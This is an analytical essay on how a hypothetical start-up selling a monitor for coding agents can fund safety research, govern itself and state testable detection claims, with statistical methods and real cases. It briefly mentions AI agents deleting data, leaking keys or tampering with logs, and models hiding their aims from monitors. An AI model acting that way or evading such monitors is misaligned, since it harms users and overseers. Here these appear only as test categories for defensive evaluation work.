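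Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that this conclusion fails if buyers can't tell whether a company has any results to show. Suppose that a share p of companies have test results and the rest have none, with no way of proving that they have none. Companies with results stay silent if their quality is below some threshold t. The silent companies are then a mixture:

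- companies without results, a share 1 − p of the market, with an average quality of 50
- companies hiding a result below t, a share p × t/100 of the market, with an average quality of t/2

Buyers can't tell them apart, so they value every silent company at the average of the mixture:

V = [50(1 − p) + (p × t/100)(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × t/100]

A company whose quality is exactly t must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so V = t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

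p × t²/200 + (1 − p)t − 50(1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If half the companies have results, √0.5 is 0.707 and t = 70.7/1.707, or about 41. If nine in ten have them, √0.1 is 0.316 and t = 31.6/1.316, or about 24.

| Companies with test results | Stay silent if quality is below | Silent companies, as a share of all | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
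|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

In the 50% case, buyers treat a company with a quality of 10 as if its quality were 41. This hurts the untested companies, which buyers also rate at 41 even though their average quality is 50.

The model also shows why companies like to test in private. In the same case, buyers would value a company at about 59 on average if it tested privately, published a good result and withheld a bad one. If it announced the test beforehand, buyers would read a missing result as bad news and the average would be 50, so being able to withhold a result is worth about nine points.

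A buyer of AI tools should be more suspicious of missing test results when the company is likely to have run the test. Nobody can build a monitor without testing whether it catches ordinary harmful actions, so nearly every company selling one has those results, and a buyer should be very suspicious if it doesn't share them. Far fewer start-ups have probably tested whether their tool catches an AI system that is hiding its aims, so missing results there are weaker evidence of concealment. A buyer can also ask whether the company has run a particular test, and a company that has hidden a result must then admit it, refuse to answer or lie.

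Both models assume that whatever a company publishes is true and complete. If the company can publish only the best result from ten test sets, a buyer who sees 94% can't see the other nine results. The models also assume that buyers draw the right conclusion from missing information, but a busy purchasing manager may not notice the omission.

### Telling different audiences different things

Wickergate spends 37.5% of its budget on safety research. Its founders could truthfully tell a donor that more than a third of the money goes to research, and tell an investor that nearly two-thirds goes to the product and running the company. If they told the donor 60% and the investor 80%, they would be misleading at least one of them, because the shares add up to more than the whole budget. But the donor and the investor would have to compare the figures to find out, and they may never meet.

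Conjecture, the London start-up that sold a transcription product alongside its safety research, raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and released the product in early 2023. Later that year, anonymous authors published a critique in which an unnamed safety researcher recalled hearing that Conjecture would tell investors it was very interested in making products, although its main focus was safety. When a reader questioned this, the authors said that several sources supported it, but did not name them. They added that they were accusing the company only of giving investors the impression that it was mainly developing products, not of hiding its concern about AI risk.

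Conjecture called the critique a hit piece, "whether intentional or not", and said it could not respond in substance to private conversations whose details the critique had obscured. The reader who had questioned the claim had also spoken to current and former staff and got the opposite impression, that the company had been open with its investors about wanting to reduce catastrophic risk.

The accusation is unproven because it rests on people whom outsiders cannot question, and neither side published what investors heard. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products in 2023, which is consistent with either account. Even if the researcher's memory was accurate, the company may only have changed its emphasis for a different audience, as most companies do. To show that it misled investors, the critics would need evidence that the fuller account would have changed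 an investor's decision.

A company can make this kind of dispute easier to settle by giving every audience the same written account of how it divides its money and staff. Conjecture could have answered its critics by publishing such an account, if it had one.

### Whether exaggeration pays

Companies would have little reason to exaggerate if buyers and investors saw through it. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and most of it concerns companies much larger than Wickergate. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of AI washing in China's stock market, found that shares in the companies that overstated their AI the most outperformed expectations for three to six months after the disclosure. Li (2025) also found a short-term gain among listed American companies, followed by a large reversal.

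Shareholders in a listed company can sell as soon as they have doubts. A start-up usually sets its share price only when it raises money, perhaps every 18 months, so a founder who exaggerates during fundraising could have the money long before anyone finds out. But venture capitalists can demand to see the product and the records first, which ordinary shareholders can't do.

The AI label alone may not attract much extra funding. *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?* (Sudarmaji, 2026) found no general premium for AI companies, and the best predictor of funding was the number of employees. This is somewhat reassuring about companies that merely add "AI" to their name, but it doesn't cover a real AI company that inflates its catch rate.

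Investors think start-ups commonly exaggerate their AI. Financial Express' *Startup 'AI washing' alarm* (2025) reports venture capitalists' estimates that three in ten do so, with some putting the share as high as 60 to 70%. These are guesses, and the wide range suggests that the investors disagree about what counts as exaggerating.

None of these researchers studied small companies that sell AI safety tools, and the health studies would be hard to repeat for them. Researchers can look up drug and device makers' trials and regulatory filings in public records, but no equivalent register lists the tests run by a company that sells a monitor for coding agents.

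The studies also compare different companies at a single point in time. To show that fundraising changes what companies say, a researcher would need to follow the same companies before and after a round. Otherwise, the link might exist because founders who exaggerate are better at raising money. The pitch documents and test logs needed for such a study are private. The law student Nisli notes that examiners from the US securities regulator mainly visit registered firms, which leaves out most early-stage start-ups.

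Researchers know more about outright fraud because court cases make records public. *Venture Fraud*, a 2026 working paper by Dyck, Fang and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed, collects fraud cases involving 654 American start-ups backed by venture capital. An earlier draft found that among companies that had recently gone public, those with venture backing were 54% more likely to face fraud charges than comparable companies without it. The cases cover every kind of fraud, not only claims about AI, and include only fraud that was detected. Founders involved in fraud also went on to start new venture-backed companies without apparent harm to their careers, so the threat of a ruined reputation may deter fraud less than expected.

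The strongest predictors of fraud were features of the deal rather than traits of the founder. In these cases, fraud was more common where contracts favoured founders, where ownership was complicated and where the company had raised its first round in a hot market. The finding about contracts is awkward for safety-minded founders, many of whom would want favourable contracts so that investors can't cut the research.

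## Protecting the safety budget and the mission

A good safeguard for safety research has to bind both founders and investors, and somebody has to be able to enforce it. Founders who fear that investors will cut the research tend to ask for more power, but that protects the research only as long as the founders want it, and founders who are short of cash may propose the cut themselves. The founders should settle the safeguard while they still have plenty of cash, because investors can demand more as the money runs low.

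### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Start-ups that want venture capital usually register as ordinary corporations in Delaware. A founder with a mission can instead choose a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is governed by the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. The company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The statute doesn't set the weight of each. Wickergate's board could spend 37.5% of its budget on safety research this year and 2% next year, and claim in both years that it had balanced all three.

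A court would probably accept the claim. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest here, so a founder whose shares would gain value from the cut could vote for it. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides that it does, so a founder who wants a stricter duty can write one into the charter.

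Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Suppose Wickergate's investors paid their $6 million for 20% of the company, valuing it at $30 million. Shareholders would then need a combined $600,000 worth of shares to sue. A researcher with half a percent would need three colleagues who each held as much. The shareholders most likely to reach 2% are the investors, who have the least reason to complain that the company spends too little on research.

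Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (*Arizona State Law Journal*, 2026) states that Delaware has no reported case of such a lawsuit. *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, adds that no court has held a company to its public-benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first PBC statute.

A PBC must also send its shareholders a statement at least every two years, giving the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts on how the company did by those standards, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company doesn't have to show the statement to anyone but shareholders. The charter or bylaws can also require more frequent statements, publication, or an outside standard or certifier. Wickergate would need at least more frequent statements, since its $6 million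 could run out six months before the law required one.

A company can also easily stop being a PBC. In 2019, Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) still required two-thirds of the voting shares to approve a company's conversion into a PBC. The current rules require no special vote to adopt or drop a public benefit, so the board and a simple majority of the shares can do either. A founder can write a higher threshold into the charter. Variant also advises describing the benefit in words that a court can check against the facts. "Safe AI for everyone" would permit almost any safety budget, but "research on detecting AI systems that conceal their actions, with published results" would be much harder to reconcile with a budget of zero.

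### Whether the form is worth choosing

On paper, a non-profit protects the mission better. When OpenAI planned to move control from its non-profit parent to a PBC, former employees and outside experts objected in an open letter. Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* explains that they feared losing the non-profit's duty to put its mission ahead of profit, which state attorneys general could enforce. But Weiss cites research suggesting that attorneys general often enforce this duty weakly.

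He also doubts that a PBC adds much to an ordinary corporation, whose directors can already spend money on safety if they believe it will pay off in the long run. Courts seldom second-guess such decisions, and venture capitalists rarely sue founders, because they want other founders to keep coming to them. I think he is right about research that improves Wickergate's monitor, but his argument is less reassuring for the research on models that deceive monitors, which no customer has asked for. Directors of an ordinary company would have to present that work as an investment, while directors of a PBC can admit that it may never earn anything.

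The PBC form may make it harder to raise money, but how much harder is uncertain. Weiss warns that investors who look at dozens of companies may skip anything unusual, and he cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, against 50,000 venture investments overall. But someone at Fulcrum Research, a safety start-up that is a PBC, noticed no investor who cared about the form when it raised seed money, and thought the same was true of Theorem Labs. Two companies are not much evidence, but they are more like Wickergate than most of the companies behind those 50,000 investments.

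### Apollo's change and its mission seats

Apollo Research, the testing organisation that Hobbhahn leads, went through all of this in January 2026. It had worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and handles administration for a project. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its tests and research was growing, that a non-profit would struggle to meet it, and that safety work needed to be done on a much larger scale.

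Donors had helped pay for the work that Apollo now wanted to sell. If the new company had just taken the intellectual property, its shareholders would have received for free what donors had given to a charity. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the property, and the company bought it from the non-profit at that value. Apollo did not announce the price, so outsiders can't judge whether it was fair. It said it had been open with its funders about a possible change and had discussed the idea publicly since 2023. It had not settled the future of the non-profit, but intended to spend the remaining funds on the same mission, for example on the science of scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing aims of their own).

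Apollo created a product team separate from its research, which philanthropists still partly fund. The venture firm 50Y led the seed round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Ralston's fund, SAIF. Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take. Apollo didn't announce the total.

Unusually, Apollo reserved the third board seat, and the sixth once the board grows that large, as "mission seats". Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. This goes further than the PBC statute, which requires directors to balance the mission against profit. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

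Mission directors can't run the company alone. On a board of three, one mission director wins a vote if one of the other two directors agrees. On a board of five, one mission director needs two of the other four. On a full board of six, two mission directors and one ally can tie a vote, which is normally enough to stop a proposal but not to pass one. A mission director can block a cut to the research if some colleagues also have doubts, but cannot force the company to spend more.

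The announcement does not specify who appoints the mission directors, who can dismiss them or whether the charter contains their mandate. These details matter as much as the number of seats. Whoever controls a majority of the shares can usually remove a Delaware company's directors. If that rule applies to the mission seats, mission directors keep their positions only as long as the majority shareholders allow it.

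Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) described a product called Watcher, which blocks harmful actions by coding agents as they happen and analyses past ones. Apollo was still studying scheming, and at the end of September Hobbhahn wrote about testifying on the subject before the US Senate. The monitoring team now had a research half and a product half that fed into each other. That may well produce better monitors, but it makes it harder to tell which salaries pay for research. Neither the update nor Apollo Research's *About Apollo* mentions the mission seats or gives the amount Apollo spends on research.

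### Weiss's case against relying on outsiders

Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, argues that seats like these often change less than founders hope, because formal votes are only part of the power in a start-up. Venture capitalists invest in stages, and a start-up that has nearly spent one installment needs their goodwill to get the next. It can approach other investors, but they will wonder why the existing ones refused. Large technology companies have similar leverage over start-ups that depend on their computing power, as do founders whose departure would leave the company nearly worthless.

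In his example, an outsider who cares only about the public controls a company. Its product has some net value to society, and a safety feature would add 10 to that value but make the product a little less profitable. An investor threatens to stop all funding unless the company releases the product at once. If the company closes without releasing anything, the value is 0.

| Value without the feature | Value with it | What the outsider does under the threat | Value lost because of the threat |
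|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Refuses to release, as it would have anyway | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Refuses, and the company closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Releases without the feature | 10 |

The outsider is sincere in all three rows. In the last row, the outsider gives way because an imperfect product is still better for the public than none. Wickergate is probably in that row, since a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions is better than no monitor. A mission director at the company would find it hard to let it fail over one researcher's salary, and the investors would know that.

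Weiss also objects that founders have spent months or years on the particular technology, while a director sees it a few times a year. An outsider who distrusts the founders' motives may block a product that the founders correctly believe is safe. He separates technical skill, which is understanding how the system might fail, from policy skill, which is understanding what a failure would do to society. Outsiders can match founders on policy. At Wickergate, however, the hard question is whether a change that halves the false alarms has raised the miss rate, and a mission director who can't read the test logs would have to rely on the founders' answer.

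Nobody seems to have answered Weiss directly, but OpenAI has at least tried to address the problem of expertise by choosing a technical outsider for its Foundation board. According to Taylor's *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded his own research group. He probably needs little help to understand a safety test, but his knowledge gives him no leverage over people who can withhold money or resign.

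Weiss's argument is theoretical, and he says two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are too few to generalise from. He also accepts that outside control can work where a company depends less on investors, where the outsiders are unusually competent, or where the technology is mature. Apollo's continuing grants therefore have a second use, because investors cannot cut philanthropically funded research by refusing to fund the next round.

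### Who controls the shares

Founders who keep most of the votes can choose the directors and block changes to the charter, but they rarely keep that majority for long. Suppose Wickergate's founders set aside 10% of the shares for staff and then sell 20% of the company in each funding round.

| After round | Founders | Staff | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% | 36% |
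| 3 | 46% | 5% | 49% |
| 4 | 37% | 4% | 59% |
| 5 | 29% | 3% | 67% |

The founders lose their majority in the third round, and the investors gain one in the fourth. Founders can delay this with shares that carry extra votes, but those shares limit the investors' power and not the founders' own.

Anthropic instead wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while still making profits for investors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It began as a public benefit corporation, then created a trust outside the company and gave it a special class of shares with the right to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. According to Weiss, the trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

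This is an example of springing governance, in which control passes to outsiders when some condition is met. It suits a young company because the founders can run it while it is small and promise to give up control before they know how much they will want to keep it. Outsiders have to be able to check the condition. Wickergate could let a trust appoint one director now and a majority of the board once audited revenue passes $15 million, the level at which sales would pay for the research if all other costs, including serving customers, took 90% of revenue. By then the company would need its investors less, which partly answers Weiss's point about leverage. The founders could still avoid giving up control by selling the company before it reached $15 million, or by persuading enough shareholders to amend the charter, so the trust would need a veto over both. Weiss expects investors to pay less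 for shares in a company whose sale they can't control.

The trustees could also do harm. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) agree with the usual complaint that such guardians do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave independent directors the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and billions of dollars in losses followed, and in 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream there permanently.

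OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Fried and Reiter believe that OpenAI may have become less safe as a result, because the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety later left. Weiss uses the episode to show that formal control can mean very little. Both readings are possible, since the board was able to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last.

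Fried and Reiter recommend a "kill switch" like Anthropic's, which lets a large majority of shareholders end the trust and remove its directors. If Wickergate set that majority at two-thirds, its investors could use the switch on their own after the fifth round, but at 85% they would still need the founders' agreement.

### Fixing the budget

Unlike these arrangements, a safety budget sets an amount. Wickergate could promise 10% of revenue, but in a year with $1 million of sales that is $100,000, enough to pay for about a quarter of one researcher. It could promise to keep spending 37.5% of its costs on research. But if revenue reached $15 million and all other costs took up 90% of it, the company would have to spend $8.1 million on research with only $1.5 million left. A safer rule would be to spend $1.5 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is greater.

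If the board votes for this rule, the same board can repeal it. The founders could instead sign a contract that requires the mission director's consent before the company spends less. Delaware law now expressly lets a company promise a shareholder that it will get a named person's approval before taking certain actions, and the mission director or the trust could hold a share in order to receive that promise. Weiss thinks this could protect a mission without a special legal form, but he notes that no court has applied the new provision to such a case and that directors might face claims that their duties required them to break the contract.

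A contract also does little to protect the research if the money has already been spent. On the day the investors pay, Wickergate could move $2.25 million, enough for 18 months of research, into an account that requires the mission director's signature for withdrawals. The founders could then stretch the $6 million to 29 months by dismissing the researchers only if the mission director agreed. Investors might object, with some reason, since those extra months could save the company.

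OpenAI's best-known safety promise had none of these supports. In mid-2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, whose job was to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited unnamed people familiar with the team's work who said it never received the computing power it was promised.

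According to Quartz, which summarised that report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. One person said OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year for four years. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker estimate that the team got around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. These accounts all rest on unnamed sources or other journalists' reporting, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz.

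The wording would have made the pledge weak even if OpenAI had kept it. Suppose it meant 5% a year of the computing power secured by 2023, and OpenAI's total then doubled every year. In the fourth year, the 2023 amount would have been an eighth of the total, so the team would have received about 0.6% of OpenAI's computing power. A pledge needs a defined base, a period and a date for reporting. OpenAI's pledge reportedly lacked clear terms for the period, and the public learned of the shortfall only after the people in charge had left.

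### A report on what the company spent

Wickergate's founders can avoid this by reporting their spending every year, using the four parts of the PBC statement. In the example below, the company is a PBC with one mission director.

> *Wickergate: annual report of safety spending, year 1.* We planned to spend $1.5 million on research into AI systems that conceal harmful actions, and to publish two studies. We spent $1,375,000 and published one study. Researchers' pay was $825,000 against a planned $900,000, and computing was $550,000 against a planned $600,000. We count pay and computing only for the hours researchers spend on that research, using monthly time records and computing bills. We do not count customer support, product quality (including work to reduce false alarms), sales demonstrations or tests that a customer requested. One researcher spent four months on product work because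 a large customer threatened to leave. We spent $1,125,000 on product quality, $125,000 more than planned, while customer support ($400,000), everything else ($1.1 million) and total spending ($4 million) matched the plan. The board will add $125,000 to next year's research budget. The chief executive, the head of research and the mission director have signed this report, and any of them may attach a dissent.

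The head of research signs because she knows what her staff worked on, and the mission director signs because his pay doesn't depend on sales. His signature is useful only if he has the right to see the time records and bills. An outside accountant could check the totals but probably not whether a particular month of work was research.

The easiest way to cheat is to relabel other work as safety work. If Wickergate called its work on false alarms "detection research", it could report $2.5 million of safety spending, or 62.5% of its costs, without spending more. The list of exclusions makes this harder, particularly if the founders write it before they know which figure they will need, and if changing it requires the mission director's consent. The company should send the same report to donors, staff and investors. For investors, it is also a statement about how their money is used, and a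 false one has legal consequences.

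## Making a safety claim that can be tested

Nobody outside Wickergate could show that its 99% claim is wrong, because the claim doesn't define which actions are harmful or what counts as catching one. This let the company count late alarms as catches and drop missed cases after it had seen the results. Either step would have broken the company's own rules if it had written down the following details before seeing the results.

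| Part of the claim | What the company has to state | What "catches 99% of harmful actions" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The release, its settings and any rented model inside it | Whether the detection rules have changed since the test |
| Harm | The events that count, described so that two people would sort them the same way | Whether deleting a temporary file is harmful |
| Setting | Where the system ran and who or what used it | Whether any of the agents tried to hide what they were doing |
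| Measure | What counts as a success, and what the percentage is a percentage of | Whether an alarm after the deletion counts |
| Number | The counts, and the range of true rates that would fit them | Whether the test had 100 cases or 10,000 |
| Choice of cases | Who wrote or selected them, and whether the engineers had seen them | Whether the engineers tuned the rules on the same cases |
| Grading | Who or what judged each case, and how often that judge is wrong | Whether the judges knew which actions the monitor had missed |
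| Known limits | Conditions that nobody tested, and failures that the test found | Everything outside the test |

"Our AI is safe" usually has to be split into several claims, one for each harm. A company that sells transcription might need one claim about words the software invents and another about who can read the recordings. It will probably have evidence for some claims but not others, and it should publish only those it can support.

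### What a clean test proves

Suppose Wickergate plants 300 harmful actions in the work of test agents, and the monitor flags all of them in time. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because a monitor that misses one harmful action in 200 on average would catch all 300 22% of the time.

If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

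(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general form, ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the risk of error that the tester accepts. With 300 cases the exact limit is 0.99%, so a clean test supports "at most 1% missed" for actions like those in the test. If the true miss rate were above 1%, fewer than one such test in twenty would come out clean.

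Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is, since 3/n is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower. A clean result also depends on how thoroughly people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part, before accepting that a drug caused no harm. Wickergate's engineers could easily overlook a miss in a customer's records, though not in the test, where they know which actions they planted.

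Ruling out rarer failures takes proportionally more test cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 prompts. Bringing that chance below 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts, and the largest set the paper reviewed has 2,100. To show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs, a tester would need about three billion runs without a failure.

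Wickergate can still claim "at most 1% missed" if the monitor misses a few actions, provided that the test is larger. These are the exact numbers for a 95% limit:

| Actions missed | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The company has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans for 299 cases but, if it finds one miss, runs 174 more and claims the second row if those have no misses. A monitor with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that figure. A team that wants to stop whenever it likes can use limits designed for this. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* estimates that they would increase the number of cases by only a small factor.

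### Choosing cases that resemble real use

The 3/n rule fails if the cases are near-copies. Suppose the engineers wrote 30 harmful commands and made ten versions of each by changing the file names. A monitor that detects one version will probably detect the other nine, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than 300, and the upper limit for 30 is 9.5%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing automated AI evaluators, shows how to report a small sample honestly. None of 20 physical components triggered a false signal, which puts an upper limit of 13.91% on the false-positive rate, below the 20% that the researchers had set in advance as tolerable. Splitting the components by operating condition gives 0 out of 54 and a more favourable upper limit of 5.4%, but the paper reports this only as description and bases its claim on the 20 components. It also states that the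 result does not mean the evaluator has no false positives and does not cover new kinds of component.

The mix of cases matters too. In Wickergate's test of 200 harmful actions, the monitor failed to flag 22 before the agent carried them out. Suppose they break down like this:

| Harmful action | Planted | Missed | Miss rate | Share of customers' real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | 120 | 4 | 3% | 30% |
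| Leaking passwords or keys | 50 | 8 | 16% | 50% |
| Tampering with logs | 30 | 10 | 33% | 20% |
| All | 200 | 22 | 11% | 100% |

The engineers planted mostly deletions, which the monitor handles well. Weighting the miss rate for each type of incident by that type's share of real incidents gives 0.3 × 3.3% + 0.5 × 16% + 0.2 × 33.3% = 15.7%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this kind of re-weighting when a company already has test cases but their mix doesn't match the conditions of use. The 95% upper limit for the weighted rate is about 21%, because half the weight is on only 50 cases.

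Wickergate should take the real mix from incidents that customers report, because the monitor's own alarms would leave out whatever the monitor missed.

### When the grader makes mistakes

People can read 200 cases in a few days, but for larger tests companies often use an AI model to grade the results. Suppose Wickergate plants 1,000 harmful actions and counts an alarm only if its message identifies the real danger, because a customer who reads "unusual file name" will probably dismiss the alarm. A grader model reads each message and marks the action as caught or missed.

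Let θ be the true catch rate, q₁ the share of real catches that the grader accepts, and q₀ the share of real misses that it rejects. The grader will then mark this share of the actions as caught:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If the monitor catches 90% of 1,000 actions, and the grader accepts 99% of the real catches but 40% of the real misses, the grader will count 891 + 40 = 931 actions as caught. The miss rate will appear to be 6.9% when it is really 10%.

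Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve the equation for θ, a correction that medical statisticians published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.931 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.531 / 0.59 = 90%. The company estimates q₀ and q₁ by having people label some of the cases that the grader has already marked.

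A grader can also make a good product look worse than it is. A grader that wrongly rejects 5% of real catches and wrongly accepts 5% of real misses would give a score of 94.1% to a monitor that catches 99%. Lee and colleagues show that the error changes direction at a particular true score, which is 75% for a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Such a grader overstates true scores below 75% and understates those above it.

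The correction also makes the result less certain. If Wickergate ignored the grader's errors, the usual 95% interval for 931 out of 1,000 would run from about 92% to 95%, which excludes the true rate of 90%. If it had checked the grader by hand on 100 real catches and 100 real misses, Lee and colleagues' formula, which allows for the small size of both samples, would give roughly 86% to 96%. About two-thirds of the variance in the corrected estimate comes from having checked only 100 real catches, so the most efficient way to narrow the interval is to check more of those.

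The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how much better the grader is than guessing, and a small value magnifies every other error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that this value can change a lot with the system under test. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. In one case, reusing a grader's error rates across two models gave a confident result in favour of the worse one. Fiedler recommends reporting the value and its uncertainty for each system, so Wickergate would need to check its grader again before comparing a new version of the monitor with the old one.

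### The 99% claim, rewritten

For the 200 cases, which people can grade by hand, Wickergate could publish this:

> We tested version 2.3 of the Wickergate monitor in September 2026 by planting 200 harmful actions in the work of coding agents on Linux servers. Each would have deleted data, leaked passwords or keys, or tampered with logs. The monitor flagged 178 before the agent carried them out. It flagged another 14 afterward, which we counted as misses. Weighted to match the incidents our customers reported last year, the miss rate is about 16% and could be as high as 21%. The monitor also flagged 50 of 5,000 harmless actions (1%). Two employees who did not build the detection rules wrote the cases, and the engineers had not seen them. Two others decided which actions were harmful before they saw the monitor's results. We did not test agents that were trying to hide their actions, or agents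 on Windows. The monitor runs on a rented model, and we will repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

Few people will read the full claim on a home page, so the page could say "flags about 84% of harmful coding-agent actions before they happen" and link to the rest. Wickergate will lose some sales if a competitor advertises 99%, a figure it can't honestly claim without a better monitor. It could publish a sample of its planted cases so that buyers can run both tools on them, but it would then have to write new ones for its next test.

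### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination is something an AI system has made up.

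By the 3/n rule, supporting the advertised limit of one severe error per 100,000 summaries takes about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe error. At five minutes each, the checking would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about twelve people. Pieces had announced that its software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but generating a summary is much easier than checking one. At the advertised limit, up to 54 of those 5.4 million summaries would contain a severe error, and the company could count only the ones that somebody noticed.

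Pieces could get the evidence more cheaply by having an AI grader screen the summaries and pass only the suspicious ones to people. If the grader caught 90% of severe errors, Pieces would have to screen about 333,000 summaries. If it flagged 1% of them, people would read about 3,300, which would take under 300 hours. Pieces would also have to measure the share of severe errors the grader catches, by planting some and counting how many it catches.

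The amount of testing needed could also depend on the unit, since "1 per 100,000" might refer to summaries or to single statements. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries, and 15,000 summaries without a severe error would support that claim.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an agreement with Pieces in September 2024. According to the announcement, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), an investigation found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The agreement imposed no fine. When Pieces advertises a metric, it must either explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also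 tell hospitals about known limits and risks. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general can end it after one.

Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company objects that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and concerns only how it reports hallucination rates. It also says it spent several years building its own system for grading the severity of such errors because no industry-wide system exists.

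That defence fairly answers the charge of dishonesty, but it also supports the requirement to explain the metric. When a company decides which errors are severe, a hospital can't interpret the rate without the definition. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the press release doesn't give a corrected rate and neither side says how many summaries were checked. About a week before the agreement became public, Pieces had announced a $25 million funding round with two health systems as prominent investors.

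### Workado and the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and claimed to have trained the tool on blog posts and Wikipedia. In its *Complaint* of August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave a different account of how the tool was developed.

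Workado's product used a model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and tested it separately on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture. Workado advertised the academic-text result to marketers without running its own test.

The students' best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%, but the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text in that category. The FTC press release loosely describes the 53% as the accuracy rate, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human texts. It would then be a poor guide for a marketer who wants to know whether others will detect AI-written copy, but it would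 seldom mislabel human writing as AI-written.

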